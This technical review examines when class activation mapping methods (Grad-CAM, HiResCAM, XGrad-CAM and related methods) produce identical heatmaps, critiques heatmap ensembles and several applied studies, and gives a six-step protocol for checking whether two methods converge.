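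On this architecture, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM must produce the same map, and XGrad-CAM would have produced it too. Bhavikatti and Stamp scaled the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps to the range from 0 to 1 and found a mean absolute difference of 4 × 10⁻⁸ and a maximum of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the largest difference is about five rounding steps.

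Bhavikatti and Stamp interpret these differences as real but negligible. They place the differences mainly at the edges of the highlighted regions and suggest that HiResCAM redistributes attention at a finer scale. But rounding errors can also look like structure if a difference map's colours are scaled to its largest value.

They attribute the close match to the small 7 × 7 grid and cite Draelos and Carin as support. But Draelos and Carin's proof depends on the pooling and holds for a grid of any size. Cai's benchmark also counts against the grid explanation, because the two methods scored differently at MobileNet-V2's last convolution, which has the same grid but comes before the ReLU.

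Testing larger images would show which of the two explanations is right. An input of 448 × 448 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid. If the small grid caused the match, the gap between the methods should grow, but according to the proof it should stay at the level of rounding error. Bhavikatti and Stamp instead propose comparing the methods at intermediate layers, where they expect clearer differences because the grids are larger. They would probably find such differences, but the gradient also varies across positions at those layers, so the result would not show which explanation is right.

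Their decision to evaluate only Grad-CAM was sound, and the identity is a better reason for it than the small differences are. All their Grad-CAM results also hold for HiResCAM. For example, they scored faithfulness by subtracting a deletion score from an insertion score. Faithfulness was highest, at 0.229, for images that plot byte-pair frequencies in polar coordinates, and lowest, at 0.053, for one of the encodings based on byte types. HiResCAM would have given the same ranking. It would not have helped with the three programs they excluded for having a near-zero gradient and a flat heatmap.

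The match does not make the heatmaps more trustworthy, though, because these networks have two fully connected layers in the head, and HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations the network used when the head has just one.

### Brain scans and five similar heatmaps

Song and Yoshida (2024), in *Explainability of three-dimensional convolutional neural networks for functional magnetic resonance imaging*, trained two versions of a three-dimensional VGG16, in which each feature map is a three-dimensional grid, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. Their data were 268 scans from 84 people. One version kept the fully connected layers, and the other replaced them with GAP and a weighted sum.

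One applied study ran CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and Eigen Grad-CAM, a variant of Eigen-CAM that uses gradients to make the map depend on the class. It reports little difference between the heatmaps but gives no measurement of it, and shows only the Grad-CAM heatmaps for lack of space.

Of these five, only CAM and Grad-CAM could be structurally identical, and only on the version with GAP. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow each convolution, and the description doesn't specify whether the heatmaps use values from before or after the ReLU. If they use values from before it, the two methods can differ. The description also doesn't make clear whether the max pooling that ends the last block remains in front of GAP, but this would not make the two methods differ, because max pooling leaves the sum of a channel's gradients unchanged.

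The architecture does not force the other three methods to match. If their maps really were similar, the reason lies in what the network learned or how the comparison was made. For instance, if all the strongly active feature maps have nearly the same shape, almost any positive weights produce the same heatmap. The heatmaps also started as blocks of 14 × 14 × 14 values, and enlarging them to the size of the brain image smooths them. The published figures average the heatmaps over all test scans, which hides differences on individual scans.

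Song and Yoshida give too little attention to the similarity between Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class, so for a given scan it returns the same map for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy". If Grad-CAM's map for the predicted class looks much the same, then Grad-CAM's map may mainly show where the network responds strongly, whatever the diagnosis. Song and Yoshida note that the heatmaps for patients highlight the precuneus and the hippocampus, and they take this as support for earlier research on the disease. Showing Eigen-CAM's maps next to Grad-CAM's would have helped readers judge how far those highlights depend on the diagnosis.

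Song and Yoshida also found that the heatmaps looked worse on the version without GAP, and they attribute this to flattening, which they say destroys the spatial structure of the feature maps. But Grad-CAM averages away the position-specific weights of a flattened head, and that alone could make the heatmaps worse. They did not run HiResCAM, which would have helped to test this. The GAP version may also have learned better features, since its average accuracy with all four types of brain map combined as input was 87.9%, compared with 84.1% without GAP.

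### Two identical maps and one different one

Some studies combine several heatmaps into an ensemble to try to cancel the errors of individual methods. Identical maps have identical errors, which don't cancel when averaged, so including duplicates only gives that map more weight in the ensemble.

Consider a GAP network with one linear layer and two feature maps, each with three positions. The first map is (5, 10, 0) with a class weight of 1, and the second is (0, 7, 0) with a class weight of −1. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both return a multiple of (5, 3, 0). Grad-CAM++ discards the second channel and returns a multiple of (5, 10, 0).

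| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Average with the shared map counted once | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 |

The left position is the hottest when all three votes count, but the middle position is the hottest if the shared map counts only once. Adding XGrad-CAM would strengthen the left position's lead to 0.88 against 0.7 without adding any information.

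In this example the majority happens to favour the better map, because with a linear head the shared map is an exact breakdown of the class score. But the result depends on how many of the methods included produce each map. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM Elementwise both give the same heatmap as Grad-CAM++ here, and adding them to the original three makes the middle the hottest again, at 0.84 against 0.7.

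### Ensemble-CAM

*Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (Shadman, Murshed and Hussain, 2025) combines these three methods, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++, on a DenseNet-161 that detects attempts to fool face recognition with a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. Ensemble-CAM averages the three heatmaps and keeps the hottest 10% of pixels. It has no weighting or selection step that could correct for duplicate heatmaps.

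Shadman and colleagues don't name the target layer, but their results show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM were not identical. For each of 4,000 test images, they kept only the 10% that the heatmap scored highest, covered the rest, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They also ran the test with random regions of the same size, but compared those results only with Ensemble-CAM's. The table lists all the results, and lower is better in both columns.

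| Region kept | Average fall in confidence | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-CAM | 15.43% | 15.90% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21.21% | 27.05% |
| Random region | 26.42% | 26.90% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.75% | 35.33% |
| HiResCAM | 37.08% | 50.58% |

The gap of more than eight points between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM rules out exact double counting in this study. The gap is also consistent with the layer that Shadman and colleagues probably used. They built on the grad-cam package, which recommends the batch normalisation layer before the last ReLU for DenseNet-161, and the methods can differ at that layer. They note that the three heatmaps looked similar on two images of fake faces and completely different on two images of real ones. Someone who had seen only the fake faces might have concluded that the methods were equivalent.

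The random regions did better than both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which raises doubts about the test itself. HiResCAM came last, even though its raw map was an exact breakdown of the class score if the target layer was the recommended one and the head was a single linear layer. A face with 90% of the image covered is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so regions may score well by keeping the picture recognisable to the network. Ensemble-CAM's lead is therefore weak evidence that it explains the original prediction better.

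Shadman and colleagues say that others can apply Ensemble-CAM to existing face-spoofing networks. On a standard ResNet with the usual target layer, Ensemble-CAM's average would be two-thirds Grad-CAM and one-third Grad-CAM++.

### MetaCAM

In *MetaCAM as an ensemble-based class activation mapping framework improves model explainability*, Dick, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) combine methods by adding up their scaled heatmaps and keeping the top $k$% of pixels. To find the best combination, they sort the methods into six groups and try all 64 ways of including or excluding the groups.

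They judge each combination with Remove and Debias (ROAD), a metric that measures the network's confidence after blurring either the hottest or the coldest pixels. The score is high if blurring the hottest pixels lowers confidence much more than blurring the coldest ones.

They tested ResNet152 and DenseNet161, but the article doesn't name the target layers, so we can't tell whether their ensembles contained duplicates. The ResNet152 ensemble would have contained duplicates if they used the usual target layer, `layer4`. The table shows what each group would contribute in that case. FullGrad, the last method, uses the gradients of bias terms throughout the network.

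| Group | Methods | Maps at `layer4` |
|---|---|---|
| A | HiResCAM, Grad-CAM Elementwise | Shared map, LayerCAM's map |
| B | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Shared map, Grad-CAM++'s map |
| C | XGrad-CAM | Shared map |
| D | Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | One map each |
| E | LayerCAM | LayerCAM's map |
| F | FullGrad | Its own map |

Nine methods would give only six different maps. With every group included, the shared map would get three of the nine votes and LayerCAM's map would get two. The grouping, which the preprint *MetaCAM* already used in 2023, is based on how similar the formulas are, so the three identical maps fall into three separate groups.

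Some of the 64 experiments would also repeat each other. Group A contributes the same two maps as groups C and E together, so replacing A with C and E changes nothing. The other three groups can be included or left out in eight ways, which gives eight pairs of combinations with the same result. Comparing the ROAD scores within these pairs would be an easy way to check whether the identity held in these experiments.

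The search can leave out duplicates only if doing so raises the ROAD score. It also cannot include Grad-CAM++ without Grad-CAM, because they belong to the same group. Dick and colleagues also considered weighting each map by its ROAD score, but identical maps would get identical weights, so three copies would still count three times.

Duplicates would also affect their measure of how much each group contributes. For every combination that includes the group, they take the difference between the combination's ROAD score and the median of all 64, then add up these differences. On a GAP network, adding XGrad-CAM to an ensemble that already contains Grad-CAM can only give more weight to the same map, but a reader might take a high score for XGrad-CAM on this measure to mean that it had added new evidence.

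Adding a map to an ensemble can raise its ROAD score even when the map contains no new evidence for the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the best combination of maps for the cat on DenseNet161 scored 0.295. Adding a map of random noise raised the score to 0.314, and adding Eigen-CAM, which highlighted the dog, raised it to 0.393. Dick and colleagues suggest that poor maps make the ensemble focus on the pixels where the maps agree most.

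Selection may also explain part of MetaCAM's gain. The MetaCAM paper chose the combination of methods and the threshold by the ROAD score on the same image used for the reported result, and the best of many attempts tends to score well partly by chance. The individual methods had the same choice of thresholds and MetaCAM still scored higher, but a single method has no combinations to choose from. For practical use, the paper recommends choosing both settings on separate validation images, which would reduce the role of chance but would not remove duplicates.

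### Identical maps as separate candidates

Duplicate methods can also distort a study in which people choose among methods. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026), an ophthalmologist and an AI specialist rated 100 heatmaps per method for retinal scans. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM were separate candidates, and neither reached the second round, in which 21 ophthalmologists rated three methods.

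The network was a Swin transformer with average pooling and a small head, so the two methods give the same map if the target layer feeds the pooling. A search routine selected the target layer, but the method description doesn't specify which layer that was. If the maps were identical, any difference between their ratings would only measure how consistently the reviewers scored.

### Whether the methods are interchangeable

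Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on CAM methods and conclude that the methods are not interchangeable because each measures something different. Grad-CAM measures which feature maps locally support a score, while Score-CAM measures which parts of the image preserve the score when the rest is masked. On most networks, the two methods give different results.

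This position is compatible with the identity on GAP networks, because two methods can follow different rules and still give the same result in some cases. For example, the mean and the median of a channel's gradients are equal in front of GAP, because those gradients are all the same.

The differences between the definitions still matter when someone moves to another network. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM may agree on a ResNet, but they are not interchangeable on the modified VGG-16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where Grad-CAM highlighted the unused strip and HiResCAM did not.

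The review's claim is strongest for methods that change what the map is supposed to explain. Finer-CAM, for example, uses the difference between the scores of two similar classes as its target, to explain why one score is higher than the other. On a GAP network with one linear layer, this replaces the class weights with the difference between the two classes' weights, which generally changes the map. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would still match on the new target. Changing the target on such a network can therefore provide information that switching between these two formulas cannot.

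The review omits the cases where the distinction matters most. It does not discuss HiResCAM or XGrad-CAM, and it excludes studies that only apply existing methods. It includes MetaCAM and lists MetaCAM's dependence on its set of component methods as a remaining weakness, but does not mention that some components can be duplicates.

Eshghi and colleagues also recommend that future papers on CAM methods report the model, the target layer, the score being explained and the post-processing. Applied studies should also report the head, because researchers often replace it. Bhavikatti and Stamp added a 256-unit layer to the head, and Song and Yoshida replaced fully connected layers with GAP, which changed the set of methods that could coincide.

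## How to check whether two methods really converge

When two CAM methods give matching heatmaps on a trained network, the architecture may have forced the match, or the maps may be similar without being forced to match. The metric may also fail to detect a difference between them, or a coding error may have returned one method's map under both names. Six steps, taken in order, distinguish these cases.

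Steps 1 to 3 and the change of pooling layer in step 5 are inferences from the algebra of the methods, not parts of a published protocol. Steps 4 and 6 adapt existing ways of comparing saliency maps, which are heatmaps that show which parts of an image mattered to a network.

### Step 1: Predict which methods must coincide

The first step is to list every operation between the target layer and the class score, and use that list to predict which methods must give the same map. The prediction should come before the measurements so that they can contradict it.

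Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM must coincide if GAP directly follows the target layer, or if only operations such as batch normalisation and 1 × 1 convolution come in between. CAM also coincides with them if a single linear layer follows the pooling. The network's code is a more reliable way to check these conditions than PyTorch's printed list of layers, which leaves out operations that the forward function calls directly. In PyTorch's DenseNet, these include the last ReLU and the pooling.

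Transformers need more care, because "Grad-CAM on a transformer" can mean several different computations. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to transformers, and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted the method. They list six places in a transformer block that could serve as the target layer, including the normalised input to the attention step, the attention matrix and the block's output.

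Tracing the operations rules out some of these. If the head uses only the class token, no information passes from the image patches to that token after the last round of attention. The patches' gradients are therefore zero after that point, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree at any later target layer only because both return a blank map, which explains nothing.

### Step 2: Measure how much the gradient varies

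A prediction can be wrong because the program uses a different layer from the one its user had in mind. The gradient reveals this. For each channel, take the gradient minus its spatial mean $\alpha_k$ and compare its size with that of the gradient itself:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\lVert g^k - \alpha_k\rVert}{\lVert g^k\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares over positions. The ratio is 0 when the gradient is spatially constant and 1 when its mean is zero. The check excludes channels whose gradient is zero everywhere.

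The value of $\rho_k$ can also indicate what separates the methods:

| Between the target layer and a linear layer | $\rho_k$ |
|---|---|
| GAP | 0 |
| A ReLU, then GAP | $\sqrt{1-f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the fraction of positions at which the channel is active |
| Global max pooling | $\sqrt{1-1/Z}$, or 0.99 on a 7 × 7 grid |

If every channel gives $\sqrt{1-f_k}$ instead of the expected 0, the chosen layer is probably the one before the last ReLU. The zero in the first row also appears in published results. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) tested plain gradients as an explanation method on seven networks. At the final layer, the localisation scores were constant on every network except VGG11 and VGG19, the two without GAP after that layer.

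The same quantity, $g^k_{ij}-\alpha_k$, determines how far apart the maps are. Subtracting Grad-CAM's formula from HiResCAM's gives

$$L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij} - L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k (g^k_{ij}-\alpha_k)\,A^k_{ij}$$

This is exact on any network. To turn it into a bound, note that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Multiplying a grid by the activations also increases its norm by at most a factor of the largest absolute activation. Therefore

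$$\lVert L^{\text{HiResCAM}} - L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}\rVert \le \sum_k \rho_k\,\lVert g^k\rVert\,\max_{i,j}|A^k_{ij}|$$

In the flattened-head example with activations 4, 2, 0 and 0 and weights 1, −1, 0 and 0, the gradient averages zero, so $\rho_k = 1$. The raw maps are $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ apart, which is within the bound of $\sqrt{2}\times 4 \approx 5.7$.

With hundreds of channels the bound is usually much looser, because differences in one channel cancel those in another. A small bound proves that the maps are close, but a large one doesn't prove that they differ. A large $\rho_k$ doesn't prove it either, since the channel may be inactive wherever its gradient varies.

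XGrad-CAM's weight differs from Grad-CAM's by

$$\beta_k - \alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(g^k_{ij}-\alpha_k)\,A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}$$

If no activation is negative, the absolute value of this difference is at most $\rho_k\lVert g^k\rVert$. If the activations are taken before a ReLU, the denominator can be close to zero, and a slight variation in the gradient can then change XGrad-CAM's map greatly.

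### Step 3: Compare the raw maps

Comparing raw maps keeps the effects of post-processing out of the result. Compute them from one saved set of activations and gradients:

```
put the network in evaluation mode
convert the network and the image to double precision

A = activations at the target layer
y = raw score of the chosen class
g = gradient of y with respect to A

for each channel k:
    m[k]   = mean of g[k] over positions
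    rho[k] = norm(g[k] - m[k]) / norm(g[k])

gradcam  = sum over k of m[k] * A[k]
hirescam = sum over k of g[k] * A[k]
scale    = largest value, over positions, of sum over k of |g[k] * A[k]|
error    = largest |hirescam - gradcam| / scale

same raw map if error < 1e-10
```

Evaluation mode switches off dropout, which would otherwise make two runs of the same method differ. Saving the activations and gradients once also avoids variation from separate runs, which may use different software. *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) describes differences in behaviour across TensorFlow versions and across frameworks as normal.

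The tolerance of $10^{-10}$ is based on the size of rounding errors. In double precision, adding up 2,048 channels can introduce an error of at most about $2\times10^{-13}$, relative to the sum of the absolute values. The tolerance is several hundred times larger to allow for rounding in the other operations. Dividing by the largest value of the finished sum would be less safe, because positive and negative contributions can cancel and leave a map so small that the rounding error is large relative to it.

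A second check is to run the comparison in both single and double precision. In double precision, a difference caused by rounding shrinks by a factor of roughly 500 million, while a real difference stays the same size. The largest gap that Bhavikatti and Stamp found, $3\times10^{-7}$, should almost vanish.

The check for CAM is to compare its raw map with $Z$ times Grad-CAM's. If the two differ by the same amount at every position, the program has probably included the bias in CAM.

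These calculations test the formulas on a network, but not the program that produced the heatmaps in question. To test the program, each raw map it produces should be compared with the corresponding map above. If the program returns only finished heatmaps, its post-processing should be applied to the reference maps first.

### Step 4: Compare the finished heatmaps

If the raw maps differ, no single measure can fully show by how much. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues used four measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity, to compare maps before and after replacing a network's weights with random ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of these measures separated maps that looked very similar, so the heatmaps need to be measured as well as looked at.

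| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The pattern of values, whatever their overall scale | Broad non-negative maps score high against almost anything |
| Spearman correlation | The ranking of positions | Changes in the values that keep the ranking |
| L2 distance | The values at each position | It has no natural unit and grows with the size of the grid |
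| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Means, variances and covariance within small windows | Regions where both maps are flat and have similar means count as agreement |
| Top-$K$ overlap | Which positions are among the hottest $K$% | Everything outside that set, and the order within it |

In the example with three feature maps, the final heatmap values are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.5 for Grad-CAM and 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.83 for Grad-CAM++. Their Spearman correlation is 1 because both methods rank the positions in the same order, and their cosine similarity is 0.97. But a uniform map has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with Grad-CAM's heatmap, so a value of 0.76 doesn't indicate agreement.

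Researchers often pair a measure of overall pattern with one of overlap. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses SSIM and top-$K$ overlap to compare heatmaps before and after quantisation (storing a network's numbers with fewer bits). Scaling also affects the comparison. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) converts heatmaps and human gaze records into probability distributions before comparing them, and warns that this conversion determines which properties of an explanation survive. For instance, two maps that differ only in total heat become identical.

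SSIM needs the most caution. For two windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero and depend on the range of the data. For values from 0 to 1, common choices are 0.0001 and 0.0009. If the raw maps have values around 0.001, these constants outweigh the other terms, and almost any two maps get an SSIM close to 1.

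A low SSIM is hard to interpret too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uncorrelated noise minimises the expected absolute SSIM among maps with fixed means and non-negative covariance, and that normalising the maps doesn't fix this. A low value may therefore mean that one map is noisy rather than that it highlights something else. This matters less when comparing two smooth CAM heatmaps than when comparing one with a map from a pixel-level gradient method. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses SSIM only as a reference and relies on correlations.

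How a comparison treats negative values can also reverse its conclusion. Binder and colleagues cite a study in which Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level method, had failed a weight-randomisation test when the comparison used absolute values but passed when it kept the signs. A comparison of CAM methods should therefore state whether a ReLU removed negative values before the maps were compared.

### Enlarged maps and blank maps

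All these comparisons are best made on the original grid, before the maps are enlarged. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) describes bilinear enlargement as implicit smoothing, which weakens fine differences and keeps the coarse pattern that the maps share.

Interpolation can raise the correlation between two maps without adding information to either. The four-cell rows (1, 1, 5, 5) and (0, 4, 4, 8) have a Pearson correlation of 0.71. Inserting the average between each pair of neighbours raises it to 0.77, and interpolating ever more finely between the first and last cells brings it to 0.80.

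Rao and colleagues observed a related effect when they smoothed Integrated Gradients maps from the input layer and compared them with Grad-CAM at the final layer. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.30 without smoothing to 0.78 with a kernel 129 pixels wide on VGG19, and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. These are correlations between the methods' localisation scores across images, so the maps themselves may agree less. Part of the increase may reflect real agreement, since smoothing a closely related method, input times gradient, roughly adds up each region's contributions to the network's output score.

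Enlarging the heatmaps also exaggerates statistical significance. A 224 × 224 heatmap made from a 7 × 7 map contains at most 49 independent values. With 49 values, a correlation of 0.1 could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.5). Treating the 50,176 pixels as independent gives a p-value below $10^{-100}$ for the same correlation.

A blank map is constant, so its correlation with any other map is zero divided by zero. Software may return an error value and then leave the image out of the average. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports that some Grad-CAM heatmaps were zero everywhere and excludes those images from its analysis. In a comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, excluding such images could remove the largest disagreements, because Grad-CAM can be blank where HiResCAM is not. It is better to count the images for which both maps, only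 one, or neither is blank, and to compute correlations only where neither is.

When programs scale a map, they add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Users rarely see this setting, but it affects how nearly blank maps look. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found Grad-CAM values so close to zero that some heatmaps stayed dark even after scaling, and it notes that choosing a suitable constant takes trial and error. The constant can also make two methods' heatmaps differ when they would otherwise have to match. Suppose it is $10^{-7}$ and Grad-CAM's raw map peaks at $10^{-8}$. The finished heatmap then peaks at 0.09. CAM's raw map is 49 times as large on a 7 × 7 grid, so its finished heatmap peaks at 0.83.

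Finally, every similarity score needs a baseline, because photographs often show the object in the centre and so even heatmaps of unrelated images overlap. Comparing Grad-CAM's map of one image with HiResCAM's map of another provides one. The comparison should cover several hundred images and report the median and the worst cases along with the mean, since one image on which the raw maps clearly differ is enough to refute a structural identity.

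Two methods' scores can correlate strongly across images even when their maps differ, because some images are hard for every method. Checking for convergence therefore requires comparing the maps themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) uses score correlations to test whether a metric behaves consistently across methods. If those methods include Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a GAP network, the two produce identical maps by construction, so their scores have a correlation of 1 and make the metric look more reliable than it is.

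### Step 5: Run a case in which the methods must differ

On a GAP network, a coding error that returns Grad-CAM's map under both names has no visible effect, because the two maps should be equal anyway. The error might be a misspelled option that falls back to a default, or a second heatmap that overwrites the first in memory. To catch it, run the same program on a network where the methods must differ. A network with a flattened head will do, but with a standard ResNet it is easier to replace the pooling layer:

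```
choose a class and keep it fixed
before = Grad-CAM's raw map with average pooling

replace global average pooling with global max pooling
G = Grad-CAM's raw map
H = HiResCAM's raw map

check that G equals before
check that H differs from G
check that running Grad-CAM twice gives G both times
```

The altered network doesn't need retraining, because the control tests the program rather than the quality of the explanation. The class must stay fixed, because the altered network may predict a different one. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, Grad-CAM's map should stay the same while HiResCAM's changes. The control should also run through any code that saves, loads or caches heatmaps, because that code can produce duplicates too.

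Rao and colleagues built a more elaborate test with a known answer, called DiFull. It arranges images in a 2 × 2 grid and connects each classification head to only one cell, so the other cells cannot affect that head's output. In their VGG19 example, the top left and bottom right cells contain images of the same class, and the head being explained uses only the top left cell. At the final layer, methods with one weight per channel highlighted both cells, but LayerCAM highlighted only the top left one. HiResCAM should do the same. This kind of test can reveal when two methods share code by mistake, and it can also show which methods highlight regions that had no influence on the output.

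### Step 6: Repeat over classes, training runs and libraries

If the network's architecture makes two methods mathematically identical, they agree for every class, but approximate agreement on one class may not extend to others. For example, LayerCAM can resemble Grad-CAM for the predicted class, where most of the evidence is positive, but differ sharply for a class the network considers unlikely. A good check therefore covers the predicted class, a similar class and a few chosen at random.

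Two methods may agree on one network only because of the weights it happened to learn, so it is important to compare them on retrained networks too. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) repeatedly trained networks of the same architecture, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. They considered cosine similarity and similar measures too insensitive to small changes, so they trained a classifier to tell the explanations of two networks apart, with an accuracy of 0.5 meaning that it could not distinguish them.

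One study trained a classifier to tell two networks' explanations apart. For networks trained to read handwritten digits, its accuracy was 0.5 when a network was compared with itself and between 0.973 and 0.979 when the two networks had different seeds. Across all the experiments, which included chest X-rays, the explanations were about 33% consistent, where 100% means indistinguishable. The study used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so this figure does not carry over to CAM methods. A classifier can also pick up systematic differences too small for anyone to see in the heatmaps.

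For CAM methods, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained InceptionV3 networks. When they compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet121, Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar of the methods they tested. They conclude that Grad-CAM hardly depends on the architecture. But its maps of chest X-rays are coarse and smooth, so they might look alike even if the networks used different evidence. Measuring the similarity between maps of unrelated images would provide a baseline to help distinguish these explanations.

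The right comparison is between methods on each trained network, which means computing the distance between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM separately for each training run and then checking how much that distance varies. It can be stable even if the heatmaps change. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes this approach with a different statistic. It finds that its main correlations between networks' attribution maps are stable across seeds, even though individual maps can vary.

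Two or three training runs may be too few. In Bin Zaqy and Bent's gaze experiment, resampling the images with three trained networks suggested a difference between two targets at 70% deletion, but the variation between the networks did not. The apparent difference disappeared with five networks. In their plant study, one ResNet18 predicted the direction of a change correctly 66.1% of the time, but after retraining it was correct 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing.

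Repeating the comparison in a second library guards against errors that a single library would repeat in every result. TorchCAM offers Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM, but its documentation doesn't list HiResCAM, so that method has to be computed with the one-line formula from step 3. Developers sometimes change published formulas on purpose. For example, TorchCAM's version of Smooth Grad-CAM++ includes a change to one coefficient, described in the documentation as a "personal correction".

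Optional smoothing must be off in both libraries. According to PyPI, the grad-cam package can smooth by combining maps from flipped and rescaled copies of the image, or by keeping only the first principal component of the weighted activations. Because the two libraries run the network separately, usually in single precision, a relative tolerance of about $10^{-4}$ is more realistic than $10^{-10}$.

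### Interpreting the results

The whole table applies to comparisons among Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM. For other pairs, such as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM Elementwise, $\rho_k$ is not informative, but the other columns still apply.

| Diagnosis | Gradient variation $\rho_k$ | Raw maps | Finished maps and scores | Case in which the methods must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural identity | 0 up to rounding in every channel | Equal within tolerance for every image, class and training run | Equal, apart from rounding and ties | Maps differ |
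| Approximate agreement | Above 0 | Differ | Similar on several measures and well above the baseline | Maps differ |
| Metric saturation | Above 0 | Differ | Maps differ, but scores are equal, and uninformative maps may score just as well | Maps differ |
| Coding error: one map under both names | Any value | Equal, even where the formulas give different maps | Equal | Maps are still equal |
| Wrong layer or different settings | Above 0 where step 1 predicts 0, or 0 with different maps | Differ although they should be equal | Usually differ | Maps differ |

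Testing images can't prove a structural identity, because the claim covers every possible image. The proof comes from step 1, and measurements can only refute the identity or show that the program matches the proof. If the raw maps agree in every tested case but step 1 gives no proof that they must, the safest description is that no difference appeared in those cases.

Scores alone are not enough to decide between the first three rows. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* bases its claim of practical equivalence on nearly equal scores. It correctly argues that similar heatmaps produce similar masked images, but similar masked images do not imply similar heatmaps. Scores near their maximum are even less informative, as in the pointing-game results of Nishankar and colleagues. Adding a random map and a uniform map to the comparison is a quick test for saturation.

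### Reporting the result

A report should name the head and the target layer, state whether the activations came from before or after the final ReLU, and include the other settings that Eshghi and colleagues recommend reporting. For transformers, Wall and colleagues add to this list how the class token is handled, how tokens are reshaped into a grid, and any averaging over attention heads.

Methods that coincide should count as one. For example, a report on a standard ResNet-50 could state that Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM are structurally identical at the output of `layer4`, include the largest relative difference between their raw maps, and list one row of results for all three.

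Independent evidence requires a method of another kind, such as occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and uses neither the gradient nor the target layer. Occlusion is slow, however. With patches of 16 pixels moved 8 pixels at a time, Bin Zaqy and Bent needed 729 runs of the network per image.

The occlusion patches must cover pixels, not positions in the feature maps. In a network with GAP and one linear layer, zeroing the same position in every feature map lowers the class score by exactly the value of Grad-CAM's raw map at that position. Occluding the target layer would therefore just reproduce that map.
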